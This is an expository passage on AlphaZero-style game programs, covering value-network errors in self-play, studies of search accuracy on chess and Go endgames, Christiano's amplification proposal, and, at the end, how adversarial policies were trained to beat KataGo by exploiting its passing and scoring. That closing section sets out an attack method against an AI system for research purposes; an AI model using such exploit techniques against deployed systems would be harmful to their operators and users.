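| 3 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 2% |

After two batches, the program rarely plays C, so the correction almost stops. By the 20th batch, the value network ranks the three moves correctly but still rates a lost position at 0.32, which is 1.32 above the correct value of −1.

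The remaining error does little harm here, since A and B look better. But in a similar position where the other moves are worth only 0.2, the same error will make a losing move look best, and the program will have to lose more games before training corrects it.

The policy network would at first make the error worse. It learns from the visit shares in the first batch, so C's prior rises from 10% towards 90%, and the next searches favour C even more. The prior falls only after lost games have lowered the values. If the program trained on its visit shares and never played the games out, C's prior would keep rising.

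### Mistakes that self-play doesn't punish

All this assumes that the program loses after playing C. In self-play, the opponent uses the same networks, so it may have the same blind spot. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the defender doesn't protect it, but the attacker doesn't attack it either. The defender goes on to win, and the result seems to confirm that the group was safe.

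Suppose a position is lost against perfect play, but the opponent finds the winning reply in only 5% of games and loses the rest. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A value network that learned perfectly from these games would return 0.90, which is the correct average for the program's own games, even though the position's value under perfect play is −1.

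The policy network's 5% prior for the winning reply often rises with training. When a search finds the reply, it gives that move most of the visits, and the policy network learns from those visits to suggest it, so later searches find it sooner. This fails if the prior is so low that none of the 800 passes reaches the reply, or if the reply's benefit appears only at the end of a long sequence of moves and the value network misjudges the positions before then.

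Training can therefore leave an error uncorrected because the games never reach the position, or because they reach it but neither side finds the moves that exploit the mistake. Researchers have mostly worked on reaching more positions.

### Starting games from other positions

AlphaZero's training games always begin at the start of the game. Some versions pick moves at random only in the opening, so games vary less and less as they go on. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) tests a remedy called Go-Exploit, which keeps an archive of positions and starts many of the training games from one picked at random. Two variants archive positions from earlier games, and two others archive positions from the search tree, including ones that no game had reached.

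Each Go-Exploit variant was trained 30 times in Connect Four and 30 times in 9-by-9 Go, for the same number of training steps as standard AlphaZero. By the end of training, the Go-Exploit programs won 59% to 64% of their games against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go. A third of the way through training in Go, they were winning 75% to 80%.

As expected, AlphaZero trained on more distinct positions from early in the game, and Go-Exploit on more from later. In Connect Four, a graph of AlphaZero's distinct positions at each depth bends downwards at the tenth move, when AlphaZero stopped picking moves at random, and declines gradually after that.

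The value networks also differed. The next table gives their average squared error in predicting the results of the program's own test games, all of which began from the normal starting position.

| Game and positions | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit variants |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, positions in games | 0.196 | 0.151–0.170 |
| Connect Four, positions in search trees | 0.161 | 0.108–0.136 |
| 9-by-9 Go, positions in games | 0.293 | 0.214–0.241 |
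| 9-by-9 Go, positions in search trees | 0.244 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero even on ordinary games from the starting position, although AlphaZero trains only on such games and they make up only part of Go-Exploit's training. Wider coverage probably isn't the whole explanation, because games that start in the middle are shorter. Go-Exploit therefore finished about twice as many games for the same number of positions, which gave it about twice as many independent results to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also measures errors against the results of the program's own games, so it can't detect a mistake that neither side exploits.

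### When the policy and value networks disagree

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that researchers can check a network on every legal position, as Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) did in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. Their AlphaZero learned to play perfectly with a search of 25 passes, but its value network was wrong about many positions. In about 4% of them the squared error was above 3, close to the maximum of 4, meaning the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

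As the example with C predicts, a program can make good choices and still have bad estimates for positions it has learned to avoid. To check this, Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that it saw every position many times. Its large errors almost disappeared. The network could represent the right values, but ordinary self-play hadn't given it the data to learn them.

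They also found positions where the policy network preferred a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Nothing in the loss function requires the two to agree. To measure the disagreement, they turned the values into a second policy by looking one move ahead,

value policy(a) ∝ exp(value of the position after a),

and computed its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the program's usual policy. This measure is a bit too strict. Because values stay between −1 and 1, the value policy can never favour one move over another by more than about 7.4 to 1. Suppose one of five moves wins and the other four lose. Even with perfect values, the value policy gives the winning move only 65%, and its divergence from a policy that always plays the winning move is 0.43. That may be part of the reason why the AlphaZero trained from random positions also scored badly on this measure despite its accurate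 values.

The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training. Some of the time, the program picks a move according to the value policy instead of its search. This leads it into positions that the value network overrates, and playing on reveals how they end. The program also compares each position with rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies, and trains on the copy whose estimate differs most from the original's.

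To test this in larger games, they made a trained AlphaZero repeatedly play the move its search rated lowest. This led to unfamiliar positions, from which they collected endgame positions that it evaluated incorrectly, 10,241 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. VISA-VIS reduced the average squared error on these positions from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

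These figures somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because the researchers picked positions that AlphaZero got wrong, and almost any separately trained network would do better on them. An average error above 1 is also still large. But the number of positions shows how much a program that plays well can get wrong in positions slightly different from those it usually reaches.

Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides the networks' faults. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) goes further and describes search as a crutch that leads the networks to generalize badly. This is plausible because a search that avoids bad positions during training also keeps them out of the training data. But the tic-tac-toe experiment doesn't show that a program trained without search would generalize better, because it changed the starting positions and kept the search.

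### Other targets for the value network

The result of a training game has another flaw as a target. The program plays some moves at random in training but not in matches, so the value network learns how a position turns out when players sometimes blunder at random.

*Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers) illustrates the problem with a one-player game in a corridor. The player earns 0.1 for walking straight to the far end. A step to one side ends the game with 0, and a step to the other side ends it with −1. If the end is eight steps away and random exploration sends the player to the bad side 2% of the time at each step, the player reaches the end only 85% of the time and averages about −0.06. A program that learns from these results will learn to end the game at once for 0, even though walking to the end is the best play.

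The experiment compared four targets over 40,000 games, with 100 passes per move, and used tables of values instead of a neural network. The last column shows how often the program reached a square near the far end.

| Target for the value | Source of the number | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the game | The rules, after all the random moves | 14 |
| Search value of the root | Average over the whole tree | 43 |
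| Search value of the most visited move | Average over part of the tree | 106 |
| Greedy backup | One leaf, at the end of the most visited line | 540 |

Only the greedy backup produced a program that preferred to keep walking at every square. This backup follows the most visited move at each position from the root to a leaf, so it ignores moves that the search tried only for exploration.

In Connect Four and in Breakthrough, a race game with pawn-like pieces, networks trained on any of the three alternatives learned faster and ended up stronger than networks trained on the game result. The three alternatives differed little in performance. The greedy backup avoids one kind of error, but its targets are noisier because it relies on a single leaf.

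Training on this target can also reinforce the network's mistakes, because the target is the network's own estimate unless the line reaches the end of the game. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether their target suffers from the optimizer's curse, which they call the winner's curse. It may well do so, because the search favours positions that the network overrates, and the target then copies the estimate found there.

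### Training without tree search

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, September 2026) reported that, in some small games, a program trained without search had better values than one trained with it. If training on search results is what corrects the networks, the program trained without search should have had worse values.

The method has no policy network and no tree. The training target for each position is the value that one step of exact lookahead gives it. The program plays the move that looks best 70% of the time and a random move 30% of the time. The random moves take it to many different positions but don't distort the target, which is always calculated from the best move.

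The network's estimates did not grow without limit in any of 20 training runs in Connect Four or 20 in 7-by-7 Hex. There was good reason to expect that they would, because the network trains on its own estimates, using games full of moves it doesn't recommend, and that combination can cause such growth.

Both games have perfect solvers, so Boige and colleagues could measure the true errors. They trained AlphaZero on the same number of examples, with between 32 and 512 passes per move. More passes made AlphaZero's values more accurate, but even with 512 passes they were less accurate than the simpler method's. Training on Connect Four took about two hours without search and about two days with 512 passes, although not always on the same hardware.

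When the programs played each other, the simple program looked one move ahead, which takes at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero made 512 passes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simple program narrowly lost in Connect Four, scoring −0.09, and clearly won in Hex, scoring +0.38.

The main comparison measured value accuracy on positions from random play, which favours a method that trains with 30% random moves. But the advantage also appeared in play, where AlphaZero's search made fewer mistakes against the perfect solver at every search budget when it combined its own policy network with the other program's values.

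Part of the explanation may be that errors cancel. One player's overestimate is the other player's underestimate, so an error changes sign each time the target passes it back a turn. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, the opponent's choices offset some of the optimizer's curse. The researchers present this cancellation as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

In Othello and 9-by-9 Go, a program that looked one move ahead lost to an AlphaZero program that made 200 search passes per move. The learned values were still good, and the AlphaZero program became stronger when its search used them. Boige and colleagues didn't test games as large as full-size Go or chess.

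So a program can correct its values without a tree search during training, at least in games of this size. It still needs the exact rules to compare moves. It also needs real results to start from, which spread backwards through the targets one turn at a time. In the larger games, it also needs a tree search to turn good values into strong play.

### Maximizing the score directly

Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, made the opposite change. They kept the tree search but stopped training the network to predict anything. Their program adjusts the network's parameters only to raise the final score, using a method called *evolution strategies*. It adds random noise z to the parameters w, plays with w + σz and with w − σz, and moves w towards whichever scored higher. Averaged over many random z, the change is

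change in w ∝ average of [ score(w + σz) − score(w − σz) ] · z.

A program trained by direct maximization scored higher than one trained with AlphaZero's usual loss on all five one-player tasks tested, which included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and finding short routes through 20 cities. Both programs used the same small network and a search of eight passes.

The networks it produced were often poor predictors. In Sokoban, and in a task of reaching targets on a grid, the prediction errors for both outputs barely fell during training. In the route problem the errors did fall, even though the networks weren't trained to reduce them. In a later version of the paper, Martin and Sandholm (2025) suggest that good scores may not require the outputs to be consistent with each other, and that consistency may be harder to achieve than good play.

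The value output can be wrong as a prediction and still send a short search in the right direction, which weakens the idea that search works because training makes the value network accurate. Training on the score also penalizes exploitation directly, since a value output that leads the search into a bad position lowers the score.

It is unclear how far the result extends, because the tasks had no opponent, the search was tiny, and the network's hidden layers had 16 units each. Evolution strategies learn from one score per game, while AlphaZero gets a training target for every position. This difference probably matters much more for a large network learning Go.

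### Amplification and distillation

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees the training loop as a model for building AI systems that are both capable and trustworthy. The loop starts with a weak judgement, the policy network's initial assessment of a move. In the *amplification* step, the tree search uses that judgement many times to reach a better one. *Distillation* then trains the network to give the better answer directly. Repeating the two steps makes both the network and the search stronger.

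Outside Go, the weak judgement might come from a system that answers questions. To amplify it, one could break a hard question into parts, have the system answer each part, and combine the answers. The system would then learn to answer the whole question in one step.

This loop appeals to Christiano because, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't need a reward that captures what people care about. It needs only a way to improve the system's judgement. If the improvement step also preserves the system's good intentions, repeating it could produce a very capable system that still has them. Christiano doesn't think tree search would preserve good intentions if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, but he hopes that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might.

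In the comments on the post, Charlie Steiner objected that tree search improves the policy in Go because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network in touch with reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable. Steiner then realized that the tree in Christiano's proposal was a tree of smaller questions, which made the comparison closer. Another commenter suggested that this tree is grounded too, because someone at the bottom has to answer without further help. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data, but pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, while breaking up a question gives no such signal.

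A different commenter was more worried about distillation, because a network trained to imitate the amplified system may not have good intentions even if the system does. The tic-tac-toe results are a small example of how distillation could fail, since a network can do well on the positions it trains on and be confidently wrong about others.

Steiner's objection can be expressed mathematically using a Go program that never finishes a game, in search or in training, and uses the search value of the root as its value target. If its value network rates every position at 0, every leaf returns 0, so every Q and the value target are also 0. With all the Qs equal, the visits follow the priors, so the policy network has almost nothing to learn either. The networks' outputs match the search results, but neither shows who is winning. A single finished game would break this agreement. In mathematics,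 a proof checker can supply a similar result, but most questions that people want answered have no equivalent check.

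## Mistakes with and without search, measured against perfect play

The usual evidence that search corrects mistakes is that it makes programs stronger. The tournament that rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055 and the full program at 5,185 also included earlier versions of AlphaGo, each with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues report ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol. The raw network, without looking ahead, was therefore nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a champion by searching on 176 graphics processors. With search, it was stronger than every earlier version.

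More training also makes a program stronger, and Jones (2021) measured how much search it can replace in AlphaZero programs trained to play Hex. On a 9-by-9 board, a program given ten times as much computation in training needed only about a fifteenth as much computation in search to play equally well. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so the choice that uses less computation overall depends on how much the program will play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds that Jones's programs gained about the same number of Elo points for each tenfold increase in training, whatever the board size. Neumann and Gros later found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating boards.

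Ratings can't show whether training and search remove the same mistakes, even if one can be exchanged for the other this regularly. An Elo rating sums up a program's results against a set of opponents in one number. If program A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all three can have the same rating despite having different weaknesses. A mistake also lowers the rating only when an opponent takes advantage of it, and a game with ten mistakes produces only one result. To find out which errors search corrects, researchers need positions where they know the true result of every move.

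### Chess endgames with known answers

Chess has millions of such positions. An *endgame tablebase* is a database that gives the result of every position with a certain set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

Haque and colleagues used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces. They kept only the 20,687,264 positions in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

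The researchers compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since starting from random play, and the strong one was the best the run had produced by May 2021. They also switched off a feature that makes Leela stop examining unpromising moves early, so that its search would behave like AlphaZero's. The table shows the total mistakes across all nine endings.

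| Visits per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 2,062,448 | 47,586 |
| 400 | 171,949 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

Without search, the strong network makes a mistake in about one position in 435. With 400 visits it's one in 29,000, and with 1,600 visits one in 232,000.

Search also corrects a larger share of the strong network's mistakes. With 400 visits, the total number of mistakes falls by 98.5% for the strong network and by 92% for the weak one. This makes sense because the search uses the same network to evaluate its leaves. Even with 1,600 visits, the weak network makes more mistakes than the strong one does without search.

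The number of mistakes varies a lot between endings. When each side has a rook, the strong network makes 252 mistakes on its own and none with a search of 400 visits. When each side has a pawn, search reduces the mistakes from 20,884 to 423, which is more than half of the mistakes that remain across all endings.

These totals are net figures, so they could hide mistakes that search introduces. In a longer account of the experiment, Haque and colleagues list the 19 four-piece positions in which the strong network's raw choice is correct but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits all choose wrongly. Search therefore introduces at least 19 of the 89 mistakes made with 1,600 visits, or more than a fifth. It still corrects far more mistakes than it introduces, fixing more than 47,500 with the same number of visits.

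### Decision depth

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by *decision depth*, which measures how far ahead the consequences of a choice lie. In a won position, it is the number of turns to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. In a drawn position, it is the number of turns in the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. For example, if Black has two moves that draw and three that lose in 15, 15 and 17 turns, the decision depth is 17.

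In queen against rook endings, the raw network made mistakes even at shallow depths. A search of 400 visits corrected all of these, leaving only mistakes at greater depths. This would be expected if search gets much of its benefit from reaching checkmates or positions just before them. However, a few shallow mistakes remained in two other endings, queen against queen and pawn against queen.

Among the deeper positions, mistakes did not rise steadily with depth. Choosing a move isn't necessarily hard when checkmate is far away. For example, the longest win in the five-piece ending of queen and rook against queen takes 131 turns, yet the strong network finds a winning first move without any search.

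The raw network's error rate depended more on how common a depth was. It made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when checkmate was close. This may be because such positions also came up less often in training, although Haque and colleagues did not count them in the training games. With a search of 400 visits, this relationship disappeared. Search can play forward from a rare position and may reach checkmate or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

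### Four positions

The positions in the next table show how the priors and values produce these results. Each row gives a winning move and a competing move that only draws. Each value is the network's evaluation of the position right after the move, from the viewpoint of the player who made it.

| Ending and decision depth | Winning move: prior / value | Drawing move: prior / value | When search plays the winning move |
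|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen, 5 | 0.097 / 0.348 | 0.107 / 0.007 | After a few visits |
| Pawn against rook, 59 | 0.284 / 0.850 | 0.323 / 0.914 | From about 12,000 visits |
| Queen against queen, 23 | 0.073 / 0.271 | 0.070 / 0.283 | Wrong with 400 visits, right with 800 |
| Pawn against pawn, 33 | 0.356 / 0.105 | 0.348 / 0.146 | From about 2,700 visits |

In the first position, Black's queen can give check from either of two squares. The policy network gives a slightly higher probability to the check that draws, but the value network rates the winning check far higher. The search switches to the winning check almost immediately.

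In the second position, White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and has to move the king out of check from Black's rook. The policy and value networks both prefer a move that draws over one that wins. The drawing move has the highest Q for about 6,000 visits, and the program keeps choosing it until about 12,000, partly because it chooses the move with the most visits. A search with an ordinary budget of 1,600 visits doesn't correct the error.

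In the third position, the raw network plays the winning move, but its value estimates for the winning and drawing moves are nearly equal and slightly favour the draw. A search of 400 visits therefore chooses the drawing move. With more visits, the positions after the winning move begin to look better than those after the drawing move, and searches of 800 and 1,600 visits choose the win.

The fourth position is a pawn race in which each side has one pawn. White wins by advancing its pawn at once but only draws by moving the king. The raw network advances the pawn, but searches of up to 1,600 visits move the king.

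The win depends on a check much later in the line. Both pawns become queens, White gives a series of checks, and on the fifteenth turn White's queen checks the black king with the black queen behind it on the same row. The king has to step aside, and White takes the queen. The value network rates the position after that last check at 0.99, but rates the earlier positions in the winning line close to a draw. At about 2,200 visits, the search has explored enough positions with the winning check that the pawn move's Q jumps. From about 2,700 visits, the program plays the pawn move.

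The king move leads to a draw, which is worth 0, and the value network overrates it by only 0.15. But the network also underrates the winning move by 0.89, valuing it at 0.11 instead of 1. This puts the win so close to a draw that even a small error can reverse their order.

### Five pieces

Haque and colleagues repeated the test on a random 1% of positions from the queen and rook against queen ending. This gave them 830,716 positions in which the choice of move mattered.

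| Visits per move | Error rate, four-piece endings | Error rate, queen and rook against queen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The raw network's error rate is about eight times as high as in the four-piece endings. When both use 1,600 visits of search, the rate is more than 60 times as high, so search corrects a smaller share of the mistakes in the harder ending. Drawn positions are especially difficult in this ending. The raw network errs in 5.2% of them, compared with 1.1% of won positions.

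Search also introduces mistakes more often. In 27 of the sampled positions, the raw choice is right and all three searches are wrong, which is about 35 times the rate in the four-piece endings. But this is a single ending, which Haque and colleagues chose partly because it contains difficult positions, so we can't tell from it how quickly the problem grows as pieces are added.

In one of the 27 positions, a rook move and a king move both win. The raw network chooses the rook move, and so does the search for its first 36 visits. Then a drawing king move gets the highest Q. Another drawing move overtakes it at 3,753 visits and leads until 80,187, when the search settles on the winning king move. At AlphaZero's speed in its chess matches, a search of that size would take about a second. The much smaller searches used in training would end before returning to a winning move.

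### A different kind of search

Unlike Leela, Stockfish uses *alpha-beta search*, which gives each position the value of its best move and skips branches that can't affect the result. Since version 12, it has evaluated positions with a small neural network. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two programs on endings with three, four and five pieces.

Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece endings, while Leela did better in most of the four-piece ones.

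Each program then searched up to 400 positions on four sets of four-piece positions where the programs had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the difference between them narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead. The other program uses alpha-beta search, which keeps no averages and doesn't choose moves by visits, so search can correct an evaluator's mistakes without either. Both kinds of search benefit from applying the game's exact rules and from reaching later positions that are easier to evaluate.

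The comparison is weak evidence of which program is stronger in practice, because a limit of 400 positions prevents nearly all of the search Stockfish was built to do.

### Go endgames with exact answers

Go has no tablebases, but exact answers exist for some positions near the end of a game. By then most of the board is settled, and the players are competing for a few points in separate small areas. If these areas don't affect each other, a solver can analyse each one by itself and combine the results. It can solve puzzles with solutions more than 60 turns long.

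In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, starting with 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so giving up a single point loses the game. The problems are hard even for experts. In *Analyzing KataGo*, Husna (2024) recounts how Berlekamp set up an endgame of this kind against a leading Japanese player and won, then swapped colours and won again.

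Husna and Müller also used modified versions of the 22 problems, in which safe stones clearly separate the areas, and two larger sets of easier positions. One set came from playing out nine of the modified problems perfectly. The other came from simplified versions of a problem called C.11. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, or more generally a move that preserved the best possible result.

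| Positions | Weak network, raw | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, raw | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 positions based on C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

As in chess, a small search helps the strong network more than the weak one on the hard problems. Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves. The larger sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves.

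The researchers then doubled the number of search visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems, roughly what the strong network scored with no search. The strong network improved at first, then began to get worse.

Some of this could be chance. KataGo doesn't always choose the same move when it repeats a search, so the percentages are averages over five runs. Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. With only 22 problems, the strong network's gain from 100 visits is between three and four more correct answers. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo finds some of the winning moves partly by luck. But they also examined individual searches of more than 200,000 visits, which show how a longer search can go wrong.

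### Two Go problems

In the original version of problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1, but the policy network gives a high prior to J13, a losing move. As the search proceeds, the evaluations of J13 get worse, and the search shifts to F11, another losing move, which started with a low prior. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits go to F11. K1 rises for a while and then falls back.

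Throughout the search, KataGo gives every candidate move a winning chance below 40%, including the one that wins by force. The search overcomes a misleading prior but replaces one losing move with another, so under the definitions used earlier, it has not corrected the error.

In the modified version of C.11, KataGo finds a winning move but abandons it after searching longer. The position has 29 separate areas on a full-size board, and four moves win. The policy network gives similar priors to the winning moves and to several losing ones. At around 1,600 visits, the evaluations of P9, a winning move, improve a lot, and KataGo begins to choose it. With more search, P9's evaluations decline again, and KataGo switches to C5, which loses. From then on, C5 gets a growing share of the visits.

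The value network rates the winning and losing moves about equally, all as likely wins. KataGo's final choice also depends on a *lower confidence bound*, a cautious estimate of a move's value that is further below the average when there is less evidence for the move. This should keep KataGo from choosing a move because of a few lucky evaluations. In the modified C.11, the bounds for all the moves end up almost the same, so they give little help in choosing between them.

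Half-point games test the value network severely because KataGo learned mainly to win, and in most games one point doesn't change who wins. In positions from the perfect games where one move improves the position more than any other, the strong network with 100 visits preserved the result 97.6% of the time but found that best move only 85% of the time. When Husna and Müller had KataGo play such positions out against the solver, with at most 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 109 of 120 games. Its losses included some simple endgames with long corridors of similar value, where it often took an easy capture worth slightly less than the best move.

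In both the chess and Go cases, search corrects a bad prior, often within a few visits, if the values are sound. If the values don't separate winning moves from losing ones, small errors decide where the visits go, and search can replace a correct raw choice with a mistake. More search then helps only if it reaches positions where the difference becomes clear. In the pawn race, the value error persisted along the winning line until the final check. In problem C.3, 200,000 visits weren't enough to get past the error.

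### When more search lowers accuracy

It's difficult to tell from a few dozen positions how often longer searches do harm. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied this in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), using artificial games where they could set the true result of every position. Earlier work on minimax, which scores each position by its best move, found that this harm, called lookahead pathology, is worst when there are many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated results, and the evaluator gives only a few different scores.

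In these games, every position is either won or lost under perfect play. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to a loss. If the player is winning, one move, chosen at random, is guaranteed to preserve the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the *critical rate*. This rate ranges from 0, where no move ever spoils a win, to 1, where every won position has exactly one good move.

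The search was UCT, which has no policy network. Its selection rule is

score(a) = Q(x,a) + c · √( ln(total visits) / visits of a ).

After the last pass, the program played the move with the highest Q.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this search can get worse even if the evaluator is perfect. The reason is easiest to see when each turn offers a choice of two moves and the critical rate is 1. Suppose a player in a won position compares the winning move with the losing one by counting how many later positions are wins for that player.

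| Turns after the move | Wins after the winning move | Wins after the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

The difference between the two moves halves with every turn, because later positions include those reached by moves that neither player should make. A search that visits all positions equally has most of its leaves at the greatest depth, where the two moves look most alike. As the tree grows, the moves' averages get closer together, and choosing between them approaches random guessing. Averaging caused the same bias in the earlier example with ten replies, where a losing move looked almost like a draw.

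More generally, if there are b moves per turn and the critical rate is r, the difference after m turns is

( 1 − r · (1 − 1/b) )ᵐ.

It shrinks faster when there are more moves and when more of them are mistakes. With ten moves and a critical rate of 0.9, less than 4% of it is left after two turns, compared with 56% for two moves and a critical rate of 0.5.

The proof requires an extreme amount of exploration. For a search of N positions, it assumes a critical rate of 1 and

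c ≥ √( N³ / (2 · ln N) ),

which is about 330 for a search of 100 positions. At that setting, the exploration bonus completely drowns out the values. An ordinary search doesn't spread its visits nearly so evenly, so the theorem alone says little about practice.

The experiments are more informative because they used smaller values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan built games 50 turns long, so that the search rarely reached an ending. They varied the critical rate, the number of moves per turn, the constant c and the evaluator, and generated 500 games for each combination. To make the evaluator's errors realistic, they collected Stockfish's scores for chess positions, using a deep search to judge which were won. They then gave each artificial position a score drawn at random from those of the won or the lost chess positions. They compared how often the search chose a winning move with 10 passes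 and with up to 100,000.

At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually lowered accuracy in every setting tested. In some games, the search chose good moves with about 100 passes and worse ones with 10,000. At a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a large c, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search had the same problem, especially at rates of 0.7 and above, so replacing averages with the value of the best move doesn't fully fix it.

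In a sample of real chess positions judged by deep Stockfish searches, between 40% and 50% had critical rates above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9. But the artificial games keep the same rate throughout, and their evaluator, unlike a real value network, makes an independent error at every position.

AlphaZero's policy network also helps if it favours good moves, because the averages then contain fewer of the blunders that made the two moves in the table look alike. Leela's strong network made fewer mistakes in total with each increase in search, which suggests that the policy usually helps in this way.

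Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting the accuracy of MCTS against the amount of search before relying on it. Leela's accuracy in the four-piece endings keeps rising up to 1,600 visits, but the accuracy of KataGo's strong network on the hard Go problems rises and then falls.

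## Attacks that beat Go programs despite search

The endgame tests above start from hand-picked positions. Another way to find a program's mistakes is to train a second program to provoke them. This second program, called an *adversarial policy*, is trained to beat one particular program, the *victim*, rather than to play well in general.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two adversarial players, both trained against KataGo. One gets KataGo to pass too early, but a few dozen visits of search are enough to defeat this attack. The other captures a large ring of KataGo's stones, and it won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move.

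### Training the adversary

The researchers stopped KataGo from learning, then trained the adversary with a modified version of KataGo's training method. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads a Go program has at least this much access.

The adversary trained by playing against KataGo. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of every game, but the adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

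The researchers also changed the adversary's search. Ordinary MCTS uses the program's own networks to choose moves for both players. The adversary's search applies the usual selection rule on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. The search values therefore measure how well a move works against KataGo rather than against good play. A move that loses to the best reply can still get a high value if KataGo's policy network almost never suggests that reply.

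This prediction is accurate for the raw network, but it underestimates KataGo when it searches. Running KataGo's whole search at each of its turns in the tree would give a better prediction, but would multiply the compute by the number of visits in that search. That is far too much compute for a victim with thousands of visits, so the researchers trained with the simpler prediction.

The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game to a strong opponent and learned very little. Its first opponents were therefore early versions of KataGo, saved partway through training. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they repeatedly doubled that network's visits, reaching 131,072 per move in the longest run.

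The adversary's network is small. One evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation as one of KataGo's, and the adversary used only 600 visits per move.

The researchers were looking for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to weak human players, even though KataGo beats strong ones. A win over KataGo wouldn't by itself reveal a specific weakness, because a better Go player would also win. They estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

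### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they couldn't escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that works without discussion, so under the rules in these games, the computer removes only stones that are certain to die whatever anyone plays. An empty area then counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it, so a single stray stone can keep a large area from counting.

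The first adversary takes one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from a few scattered stones. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo the easy winner. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

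Even a small search mostly defeats this attack. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A version of the adversary that correctly predicted KataGo's search still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16, and it failed from 32 visits on. The network's error is very large, but a short search can correct it because the end of the game is so close. If KataGo considers a pass, the game can end on the next turn, and the search then uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate.

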